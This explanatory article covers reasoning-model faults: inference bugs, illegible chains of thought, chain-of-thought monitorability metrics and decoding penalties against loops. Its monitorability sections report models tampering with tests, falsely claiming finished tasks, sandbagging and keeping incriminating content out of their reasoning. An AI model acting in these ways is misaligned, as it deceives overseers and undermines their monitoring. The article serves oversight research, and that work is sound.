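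For the capability test, OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* recommends first checking that the provider handles tool calls and message formats correctly, then running AIME with 16 attempts per problem and GPQA with eight, and comparing the scores with OpenAI's published ones. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), from the team behind the Kimi models, uses AIME because its long outputs reveal storage bugs and damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. Unfinished answers are also worth counting. When nostalgebraist first tried R1 on Azure, many responses had no final answer, apparently because the model had run out of room while reasoning.

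Detecting a difference between providers isn't enough to show that one has a fault. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference version on 2,000 prompts, and the scores varied substantially. A large difference can come from degraded inference or from a harmless choice, such as a different template for formatting the conversation. Measuring accuracy helps distinguish the two. Average accuracy can still be good when a fault is intermittent, as Anthropic's was, so someone should also read a random sample of traces and search them for characters that don't belong.

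A model's results in one numeric format don't automatically hold in another, even a more precise one. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether models use knowledge of later events in decisions set in the past, ran the same Qwen3.6-27B weights in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats. The 4-bit version behaved much like the 8-bit reference on every measure, but the 16-bit version did not.

Many apparent model faults come from the sampling settings. When users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, the developers traced a significant portion of them to wrong settings, then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on their own service. The right values differ even between models from one developer. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for the R1 series, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text, but 1.0 for the newer V4 Pro. The hosting company Together AI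 warns that lower values can make V4 Pro's reasoning collapse.

Jose attempted the last check by comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but the comparison can't separate the effect of RL from that of the server unless both models run on a setup known to work. Training can produce gibberish, for example when RL uses a high temperature, as a later section describes.

### Two meanings of "useful"

In the rerun post, nostalgebraist wrote that the gibberish at Targon "was not helping the model reach the right answer". Jose objected that text can help and still be worse than the readable text the model could have written instead. nostalgebraist had meant that the gibberish did not help compared with readable text. nostalgebraist also suspected that it was no better than stopping early, but had not tested that.

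If gibberish improves accuracy only compared with no text, a developer could train the model to write readably and lose little or no accuracy. If gibberish improves accuracy compared with readable text, making the model write readably lowers accuracy, and RL that rewards only correct answers will tend to favour the gibberish.

Jose's truncation test compares garbled text with no text, but it also removes any sensible reasoning after the cut. As one commenter pointed out, if a trace contains some nonsense, then a useful step, then more nonsense, cutting before the first nonsense lowers accuracy even if the nonsense does nothing. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results, but smaller chunks don't solve this problem, since the later text is still missing. The model also had to answer from an unfinished trace, which is unusual for it. When Jose let it continue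 reasoning instead, it often wrote at least as much again.

Even a clean result would not show that the gibberish means anything. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer immediately after inserted filler, such as a list of animals or a run of numbers. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about the question. It still raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points over answering without filler, though never to the level of a normal chain of thought. The extra tokens may have given the models more computation. The effect varied with the task and the filler. With Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with multi-step arithmetic.

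Jose drew 100 responses from QwQ to every question and checked whether legibility went with correct answers. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged close to zero (*r* = 0.061). Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. But when QwQ has trouble with a response, that response may become longer, less legible and more likely to be wrong, which could hide a benefit from the illegible text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* gave QwQ complete traces and asked it to answer from them. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. Neither experiment gives good evidence that illegible reasoning works better than readable reasoning.

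### By-product, habit or code?

Jose considered three explanations for gibberish that does come from the model. It could be a useless by-product of unstable RL. It could be vestigial, a leftover habit that training rewarded because it happened to appear in successful attempts. Or it could be a kind of code, in which the model compresses useful reasoning into text that people can't read.

Jose thought a code unlikely, because illegible responses were no more accurate than legible ones and the Claude models did very well with readable reasoning. The drop in accuracy after truncation seemed to rule out a pure by-product, which left habit as the remaining explanation. RL could reinforce such a habit because it rewards a whole successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. Jose also cites work in which a small share of tokens, often those that link one line of reasoning to the next,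 accounted for most of RL's effect, so the words around them might drift without much effect on the reward. The by-product explanation is still possible, though, because of the problems with the truncation test.

"Vestigial" has two meanings here. Caleb Biddulph, who proposed the idea, meant tokens that are useless to the finished model, though removing them can still lower accuracy because the model is used to seeing them. In one of Biddulph's experiments, a model's accuracy at judging loan applications fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning, and Biddulph attributed the drop to confusion. Jose used the word for tokens that carry no reasoning but prompt the model to do useful computation internally, much as filler might.

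Biddulph suggested an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Remove the illegible words from a model's traces, or replace them with dots, and fine-tune the model on the edited traces with its original answers. The fine-tuning gives the model time to get used to their absence. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Remove the words, no retraining | Remove the words and retrain | Replace with dots and retrain |
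|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Little or no loss | No loss | No loss |
| Leftover habit | Some loss | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers |
| Extra computation | Loss | Loss remains | Accuracy recovers |
| Compressed reasoning | Loss | Loss remains | Loss remains |

Another commenter was 90% confident that removing the illegible content and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3% for any of the models in Jose's study. Jose expected a larger loss where the reasoning was as illegible as o3's, but had not run the experiment. The illegible content would have to be removed carefully. When Jose once asked a Claude model to explain a garbled passage, it only reported being confused, so an automatic editor might delete words that matter. Retraining might also teach the model a new way to solve the problem, so even a full recovery in performance might show only that the gibberish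 was replaceable.

o3 may need more than one explanation. In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a commenter argued that an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word several times in a row, and that o3's "disclaim disclaim" looks more like a style that drifted because nothing rewarded ordinary English. Other words do seem to carry meaning. OpenAI found that o3 in training used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, even more often than "OpenAI" in a set of alignment tests, generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. A monitor that discarded every odd word would lose that information.

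## How can one test whether a fix repairs reasoning or only hides the fault?

A fix repairs reasoning if it removes the cause of the fault, and only hides the fault if it removes just the visible sign. For example, a small model may keep restating a problem because it never learned the next step. After a repair, it takes that step, but if the fault is only hidden, it stops restating the problem and guesses. For oversight, a repair also has to leave the written reasoning as informative as before. If a model stops writing gibberish because it now does the same work without writing anything down, its reasoning is no easier to monitor.

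Nobody can observe the cause directly in a large model, but repair and masking predict different results in four tests:

| Test | What to do | After a repair | Sign of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Switch the fix off and run the same prompts | The fault stays away | The fault returns |
| Efficiency | Compare the number of steps with a good learner's, at equal accuracy | About as many steps | Many more steps |
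| Alteration | Cut or change the reasoning | The answer depends on it at least as much as before | The answer depends on it less |
| Monitoring | Have a monitor predict behaviour from the reasoning | It predicts as well as before | It predicts worse |

### Removing the fix

A decoding fix always fails the removal test because it doesn't change the weights, so the model loops as often as before once the operator switches the fix off. Failing the test shows that the cause remains, but it doesn't show that the fix is harmful. The operator can leave the fix on, and sometimes there is very little to repair.

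On the star graph with five equally likely branches, temperature masks the model's small errors, and the result is as good as a repair. The model that Pipis and colleagues trained reached the goal in 44% of walks under greedy decoding and in about 99% with sampling. At a temperature of 1, its walks averaged 29.56 nodes, against 29.92 for the teacher. The teacher's average should be about 30, because it needs five tries on average to find the right branch and each try visits six nodes (the start, the root and four on the branch). A decoding fix also can't teach a model to hide anything, because it doesn't train the model, though it can still spoil individual answers.

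Removing a training fix is harder, since the change is in the weights. A developer can drop the penalty and continue training with the original reward, or turn off every decoding aid and try prompts unlike those used in training. Pipis and colleagues tried a training fix on the same graph. They changed the training walks so that, after the first visit to the root, each branch already tried became less probable by 0.1. Under greedy decoding, the new model never took the same branch twice and always reached the goal.

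But passing the test shows only that the change lasts. If a penalty has taught a model to leave suspicious plans out of its reasoning, the model may keep doing so after the penalty ends. The test also covers only one fault at a time, so a model that has replaced loops with padding would pass.

### Counting the steps

A higher temperature worked less well when the star graph contained a hard choice. In the version where the teacher sometimes explored wrong branches, the model looped much less at a temperature of 1 than under greedy decoding. But its walks averaged 67.4 nodes, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Within the same token limit, the model reached the goal about 72% of the time, while the teacher almost always did. The model still gave too little probability to the right branch and made up for this with extra attempts.

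There is no known perfect learner for real reasoning, so the model has to be compared with its teacher or a stronger model instead. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students largely stopped looping, but their responses were still substantially longer than those of their teacher, QwQ-32B.

A low step count is weaker evidence than a high one. A length penalty can make a model stop early without teaching it the step it was missing, so step counts must be compared at equal accuracy. Even then, the model may have moved some of its work out of the text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do far more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could. Such a model could write short, accurate and tidy traces that leave out most of what a monitor needs.

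### Altering the reasoning

The alteration test checks whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. If a fix produces neat reasoning that a researcher can delete or rewrite without changing the answer, the model may no longer be using that text. However, the model could also have used the original text and then, after the alteration, worked out the answer again from the question or the remaining text.

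A changed answer is also ambiguous, as in Jose's truncation test. Retraining on only the legible parts is meant to remove some of that ambiguity. Text can also help a model reach its answer without being a correct explanation of how to get there.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) examined that last possibility in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is three more than the number of ilea in each manatee, so 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so also 21. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces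 to 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which reduces to 14.

Suppose a trace adds the number of ilea to the number of manatees rather than to the number of salivary glands. There are 21 of each, so the arithmetic is right and the answer is still 14. But the step makes no sense for this problem, and the checker rejects it.

The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They then gave it 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty:

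| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. Of these, 384 were well formed and free of arithmetic errors, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Nearly all of the 384 used the wrong inputs for some step. A grader scoring them for legibility would have had no reason to mark them down. The model also had no incentive to hide anything.

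The 31.6% figure should not be generalized to large models or ordinary mathematics. Small remainders often coincide, and multiplying by zero erases earlier mistakes, so a wrong step is unusually likely to leave the answer intact. Puduppully and colleagues showed that a readable derivation next to a correct answer may not be a derivation of that answer, but they did not measure faithfulness or a monitor's accuracy.

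They also trained models on damaged traces. For some, they scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences and left the rest intact. For others, they attached a trace from an unrelated problem. Accuracy was as follows:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
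| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. No model trained on damaged traces wrote a valid trace. The model trained on other problems' traces wrote orderly sentences but did slightly worse than the model that wrote no reasoning. The models that began with a scrambled block did much better on problems with 15 operations, probably largely because intact sentences followed the block. A grader who looked only at the prose would therefore rank these traces in the wrong order.

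Brevity can also be misleading. At 15 operations, the model trained on traces without unnecessary steps left such steps out 99.9% of the time, compared with only 40.2% for a model trained on traces that calculated everything. But when the researchers kept a problem's text and asked about a different quantity, the first model sometimes still calculated things that only the original question needed, so its concise traces depended heavily on how the training questions were posed.

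### Scoring a monitor

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measure directly what a monitor can predict. Their monitor is a language model that reads another model's output and judges, for example, whether that model cheated. The score, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving runs and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a training penalty then makes the traces tidier but halves the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, the score falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. That is not much better than flipping a coin for each run, which would score 0.25. This fix could still pass the removal test, because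 the new behaviour is in the weights, and it could also raise the legibility score.

Ordinary accuracy would barely reflect the loss. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, the monitor judges 8,990 runs correctly before the fix and 8,950 after it, so accuracy falls from 89.9% to 89.5%. Unlike accuracy, g-mean² doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. This matters because a fix may also change how often misbehaviour occurs.

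Training can also raise the score. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of compression.

### How to know what the model really did

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the truth about each run. Guan and colleagues get it in three ways, across 13 evaluations.

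In an intervention evaluation, they change one thing in the prompt and see how the model's behaviour changes. Say a model picks option D in 25% of its answers to a question, and in 85% once the prompt includes a hint that D is correct. The hint has added 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers. The researchers can't tell which ones, so they ask only that the monitor flag at least that share. Let *a* be the share of answers that are D with the hint, *b* the share without it, and *m* the share of the D answers given with the hint for which the monitor reports an influence. Then

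$$R = \frac{a-b}{a}, \qquad \text{TPR}_{mc} = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{R}\right)$$

They multiply this adjusted rate by the geometric mean of the two true negative rates, one with the hint and one without:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}_{mc} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{hint}} \times \text{TNR}_{\text{no hint}}}$$

The rule is lenient. A model that follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options would also pick D in 85% of its answers. The hint would then be responsible for 80/85, or 94%, of those D answers. A monitor that flagged 71% of the D answers would get a full score while missing at least a quarter of the answers the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes more generally that researchers usually can't identify which outcomes an intervention caused. The rule also excludes hints that change the reasoning but not the answer.

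For process evaluations, experts list every known method for solving a problem. One physics question asks for a muon's speed, given its average lifetime and the distance it travelled, and has three valid methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. If the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for evidence of any listed method. A wrong answer may still come from a valid method and an arithmetic error, so there are no reliable negatives, and the researchers set the true negative rate to 1.

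Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result shows whether the model misbehaved. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with them. Monitors caught most such misbehaviour, but they did worse when a model's tools were broken and it falsely reported that it had finished the task. Lying about this takes hardly any reasoning, so the trace may contain no evidence for a monitor to detect.

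### Longer reasoning, RL and model size

Using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, Guan and colleagues found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The monitor also did much better when it saw only the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final answers. They lengthened the reasoning by raising the model's effort setting, so the finding doesn't show that padding or loops help a monitor. A fix that shortens reasoning may still make a model somewhat harder to monitor, so scores from before and after the fix are easier to interpret when compared at matched lengths as well as matched effort.

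The researchers tracked monitorability during RL in two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex run. In both runs, it largely tracked the length of the reasoning. Two runs are limited evidence, and the researchers still expect that RL could teach models to compress their reasoning, especially under length penalties.

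OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes a study of model size in which researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same RL tasks. According to the summary, a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing power and may sacrifice a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The researchers trained each size only once, and the medium model didn't fit the trend.

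OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that Astra's monitorability score is lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the drop. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some architectural changes let models do more without written reasoning, while RL and model-generated training data can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

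### Running the test on a fix

Since April 2026, other developers have been able to run much of the suite. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets, the code for g-mean² and a correction for noise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the evaluations to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

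The correction matters for anyone comparing a model before and after a fix. Late in one RL run in the original study, the model had almost stopped sandbagging, but monitorability seemed to fall because the evaluation treated ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. The new method uses 18 of the 30 responses in each condition to check that the intervention has a clear effect, and calculates the score from the other 12, so that a lucky sample can't both qualify a problem and inflate its result. From about step 600 of that run, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, and the researchers now treat the score there as too unreliable to report. A fix that improves behaviour could likewise leave too few cases to measure, and the old scoring method might make the improvement look like concealment.

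A narrow loss is easy to overlook in an average. When Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for not mentioning three topics, its score fell in only one of the 13 evaluations. They also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured reasoning written by OpenAI models.

Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report legibility, faithfulness and detection separately, along with uplift, which is how much better a monitor does when it sees the reasoning as well as the actions. Uplift can be negative. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither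 the number of records nor a reason for the difference. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, but plausible explanations in the reasoning may also have misled the monitor. If so, a fix that makes reasoning more fluent could cause a monitor to miss more violations, and only a comparison with and without the reasoning would reveal this.

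## What do temperature and repetition penalties change?

Temperature and repetition penalties can both get a model out of a loop, but neither can supply a step the model failed to learn. How well they work therefore depends on how wrong the model's original probabilities were.

### Temperature and the stuck student

If option *i* has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

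$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This is the softmax formula in another form, because a logit equals the logarithm of a probability plus a constant.

Take the student on the five-branch star graph, which gives each branch 0.14 at the root and going back 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so going back has a weight of 0.3² = 0.09 and each branch has 0.14² = 0.0196. The six weights add up to 0.188, which makes the probabilities 48% and 10%. The same calculation at other temperatures, for the student and for its teacher, gives:

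| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the right branch | Teacher takes the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 60% |

Lowering the temperature makes the teacher more reliable but leaves the student stuck at the root more often. Raising it helps the student only a little, because all six options approach the same probability and the chance of taking the right branch never exceeds one in six. When the student does leave the root, it takes the right branch one time in five at any temperature, because the five branches are equally probable.

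Pipis and colleagues measured much the same thing in a trained Transformer. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of walks, since many walks ran out of tokens while going back and forth between the start and the root. At every higher temperature they tried, it reached the goal about 20% of the time, the same rate as guessing. Going back and trying again didn't help, because the training walks contained no examples of trying a second branch, and the model had learned to return to the one it had already picked.

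Reasoning models do try other approaches, so they have more to gain from a second attempt. To imitate this, the researchers changed the walks so that the teacher took the right branch half the time, took one of the wrong branches 20% of the time, and went back 30% of the time. A student that can't tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 0.14. In this version, described earlier, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 nodes at a temperature of 1.

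That length fits the probabilities fairly well. A walker that follows the teacher's probabilities needs 24.5 nodes on average, and one that gives every branch a probability of 0.14 on every visit needs about 87. The trained model's average is lower at least partly because a token limit cut off its longest walks. The model's accuracy fell slightly at very high temperatures because it sometimes jumped between unconnected nodes.

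The student's error is small on the graph with five equally likely branches, where it gives its most likely branch a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.2. Even at a temperature of 0.2, that probability rises to only 0.25, so the student soon takes a different branch. The trained model visited its most-visited branch 11.8 times per walk under greedy decoding and about 2.1 times at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1, its walks were about as long as the teacher's. A moderate temperature is therefore enough when the learning errors are small, but it masks large ones.

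### The same pattern in real models

Pipis and colleagues also repeated their test on the letter-pair problem at a higher temperature. When they raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the number of OpenThinker3-1.5B's 50 continuations with a useful insight rose from 1 to 8, while its teacher's share stayed at about two-thirds. The higher temperature helped the student, but most of the gap between the two models remained.

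Heavy compression offers another check, because it adds errors to a model that previously worked. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6 in models whose weights have only 2 bits each:

| 2-bit model | Temperature | Responses that loop | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 0 | 28.8% | 60.6% |
| 32B | 0.6 | 18.0% | 65.0% |
| 8B | 0 | 94.6% | 16.0% |
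| 8B | 0.6 | 90.2% | 17.2% |

Temperature removed over a third of the loops in the 32B model, which was still usable after compression, but had almost no effect on the 8B model, which compression had badly damaged.

### Loops that survive a high temperature

*Circular Reasoning* ran the open models on LoopBench at three temperatures. Sentence loops nearly vanished at 1.0 in most of the reasoning models, but loops of digits often didn't:

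| Model | Statement loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Numerical loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 61% / 45% / 4% | 31% / 17% / 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% / 4% / 1% | 33% / 26% / 18% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 18% / 9% / 4% | 45% / 14% / 21% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33% / 13% / 9% | 20% / 28% / 39% |

The number of candidate tokens also rose with each increase in temperature (the top 5, then 15, then 30), so the improvement can't be attributed to temperature alone.

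Sampling has little effect once a model is nearly certain of the next digit, but this doesn't explain why numerical loops became more common in Phi-4-reasoning as the temperature rose. Perhaps fewer runs got caught in a sentence loop before reaching the digits, but the published rates can't confirm this.

*Amplify Adjacent Token Differences* (2025) tested fine-tuned models on AIME problems and found the best results at temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8. Lower temperatures led to more cyclical reasoning and lower accuracy, while performance also tended to decline at higher temperatures.

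Part of the decline comes from how temperature interacts with top-p. Programs usually apply the temperature first, which moves probability into the tail, so the smallest set of tokens that adds up to 95% includes many more bad ones. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested six models on recent competition mathematics at a temperature of 1.3. Accuracy fell to 27.4% with top-p at 0.95, but was 40.2% with top-nσ, about the same as at a temperature of 1. Top-nσ keeps only the tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature scales the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept.

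An operator can therefore add randomness to break loops more safely by also changing the cut-off rule. But top-nσ can't raise the student's chance of taking the right branch, because it doesn't change the order of the candidates.

### Three penalties on used tokens

Temperature never changes which token ranks first. Repetition penalties can. There are three common ones, and they differ in how they treat a token that has appeared *cᵢ* times:

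$$\text{Repetition:}\quad u_i' = \begin{cases} u_i/\theta & \text{if } c_i>0 \text{ and } u_i>0\\ \theta\,u_i & \text{if } c_i>0 \text{ and } u_i\le 0\\ u_i & \text{if } c_i=0\end{cases}$$

$$\text{Presence:}\quad u_i' = u_i - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[c_i>0] \qquad\qquad \text{Frequency:}\quad u_i' = u_i - \beta\,c_i$$

Here *uᵢ* is the token's logit and **1**[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A token with a logit of 20 ends up as follows:

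| Penalty | After 1 use | After 200 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, θ = 1.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Presence, α = 1.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Frequency, β = 0.3 | 19.7 | −40 |

The presence penalty is the simplest of these penalties. A value of 1.5 divides a used token's odds relative to any unused token by *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, no matter how many times the token has appeared. If the program subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature, as is common, a lower temperature makes the penalty stronger. At a temperature of 0.6, the odds are divided by about 12.

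The presence penalty would help the star-graph student on its first visit to the root. The start is already in the walk and the branches aren't, so a penalty of 1.5 cuts the chance of going back to the start from 30% to 9% and raises the chance of taking each branch to 18%. The student will also tend to avoid branches it has already tried. Pipis and colleagues note that this resembles their training fix, in which the walks themselves discouraged a second visit to the same branch. The penalty doesn't help the student choose which branch to take first.

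The repetition penalty divides the positive logits of tokens that have already appeared. This lowers high logits more than low ones, so the effect is largest where the model is most confident. Late in a long trace, nearly every plausible token may already have appeared. If their logits are all positive, dividing them by 1.1 is the same as raising the temperature by 10% among those tokens. A long calculation soon uses all ten digits, so this may be one reason why digit loops persisted in *Circular Reasoning*, which used a repetition penalty of 1.1 at all three temperatures.

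The frequency penalty causes the most trouble in reasoning traces because it grows each time a token is used. At 0.3 per use, a token that has appeared 200 times has its logit lowered by 60. That divides its odds by about 10²⁶, which effectively bans it. In a trace of several thousand tokens, the penalty first suppresses the most necessary tokens, such as "the", "is", spaces and full stops.

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that QwQ-32B, working on an AIME problem with this setting and greedy decoding, repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then moved on to another token and repeated that. A token that starts 10 logits ahead of the next most likely token can appear 34 times before it falls behind, and by then the preceding text makes a return to normal prose unlikely.

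### The Lempel-Ziv penalty

All three penalties count single tokens, but a loop repeats a sequence of tokens. The penalties therefore can't distinguish the word "so" appearing in 50 different sentences, which may be harmless, from the same 30-word sentence appearing for the fifth time. Ginart and colleagues at Salesforce wanted a penalty that could, so that people could run reasoning models with greedy decoding and get the same output every time.

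They borrowed the idea from LZ77, a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. It saves space by replacing repeated text with a pointer that means "copy this many symbols from this far back". Text that compresses well is therefore repetitive, and the penalty steers the model away from tokens that would make its output easier to compress. At each step, the program does the following:

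1. It takes the most recent 32 tokens and searches the 512 tokens before them for the longest match.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how many bits the compressor would need to add if that token came next.
3. It multiplies this number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's logit, so tokens that are harder to compress gain more.
4. It picks a token in the usual way and repeats the process on the longer text.

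The number of bits in the second step, leaving out constants that affect all tokens equally, is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases}\log_2 V & \text{if the token is not in the window}\\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if it is in the window but does not continue the match}\\ \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right)-1 & \text{if it continues the match}\end{cases}$$

*V* is the vocabulary size, δ is the distance back to the token's earlier use, and *l* and *d* are the length and distance of the match. A new token adds a lot to the compressed size because the compressor must write it out in full. A token that continues a match adds almost nothing, since the compressor only extends an existing pointer by one token.

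Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the model is repeating a 40-token sentence:

| Next token | Bits | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the repeated sentence (*l* = 32, *d* = 40) | −1.0 | −0.15 |
| In the window 100 tokens back, but breaks the repetition | 6.6 | +1.0 |
| New to the window | 17.0 | +2.5 |

The repeating token loses 2.7 logits relative to a new word, and the gap can't grow much beyond that. Common words always remain usable, and any word recovers fully once its last use leaves the window. Most of the drop applies as soon as a token continues a match of any length. Lengthening the match from 1 token to 32 takes off less than another 0.15.

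The small size of the penalty also limits when it can work. Under greedy decoding, it changes the choice only if another token is within about 2.7 logits of the top one. In an established loop, the next token may have a probability of 99.9%, which puts it at least 6.9 logits ahead. The penalty presumably has to break the loop during the first few repeats, at a word where the top token's lead is still fairly small.

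Ginart and colleagues tested it on QwQ-32B and the 14B R1-distilled Qwen with GPQA and AIME questions, allowing responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They averaged scores over five runs. To detect loops, they used a GPT-4o judge and a search for strings that appeared at least 20 times. For comparison, they tried repetition penalties from 1.1 to 1.5 and frequency penalties from 0.1 to 1.0.

The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values. The best repetition penalty helped somewhat, but up to about 4% of responses still looped at low temperatures. The Lempel-Ziv penalty nearly eliminated loops at all temperatures, including greedy decoding, without lowering benchmark scores. After briefly comparing strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the researchers settled on 0.15 because 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. They chose the two window lengths by intuition.

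The extra computation slowed text generation by 0.55% in a 1.5B model and by 0.03% in a 32B model, where the main computation takes much longer.

This is good evidence that a better-designed penalty can stop verbatim loops in two models of this kind. The researchers expect worse results when a user wants repetition, for instance the letter "a" 100 times. Long division could cause a similar problem. The decimals of 1 ÷ 193 repeat every 192 digits, which fits inside the window, so the penalty would make the correct digits less likely. The penalty would also miss loops whose cycle is longer than the window, and most loops that repeat an idea in different words, because a compressor finds little matching text in them.

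### What developers recommend

DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.6 for R1, within the range of 0.5 to 0.7 mentioned earlier. It also set its website and app to 0.6 for the R1-0528 version. For the August 2026 version of V4 Pro, it recommends a temperature of 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 for agent tasks and 1.0 (no cut-off) for everything else.

Alibaba's Qwen team has moved in the same direction, though its advice on penalties varies:

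| Model, in thinking mode | Temperature | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, compressed version | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, general tasks | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, general tasks | 1.0 | 0 |

Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding with Qwen3 because it can worsen performance and cause endless repetition. It recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 for compressed models in particular and allows any value up to 2. Higher values may occasionally cause language mixing and a slight drop in performance.

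The formula suggests why. After a few thousand tokens of English reasoning, most common English words carry the penalty, while their Chinese equivalents don't. If an English word has a probability of 90% and its Chinese equivalent 1%, a presence penalty of 1.5 reduces the odds in favor of the English word from 90:1 to about 20:1 at a temperature of 1. Over a long trace, that is enough to produce quite a few foreign words. So a penalty meant to prevent repetition can cause language mixing, which a researcher might wrongly blame on the model's training.

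Some users may have the presence penalty on without having chosen it. The hosting company Doubleword repeats Qwen's warning about language mixing for Qwen3-14B and applies a presence penalty of 1.5 by default. The penalty is one of the sampling settings to check before retraining a model that mixes languages.

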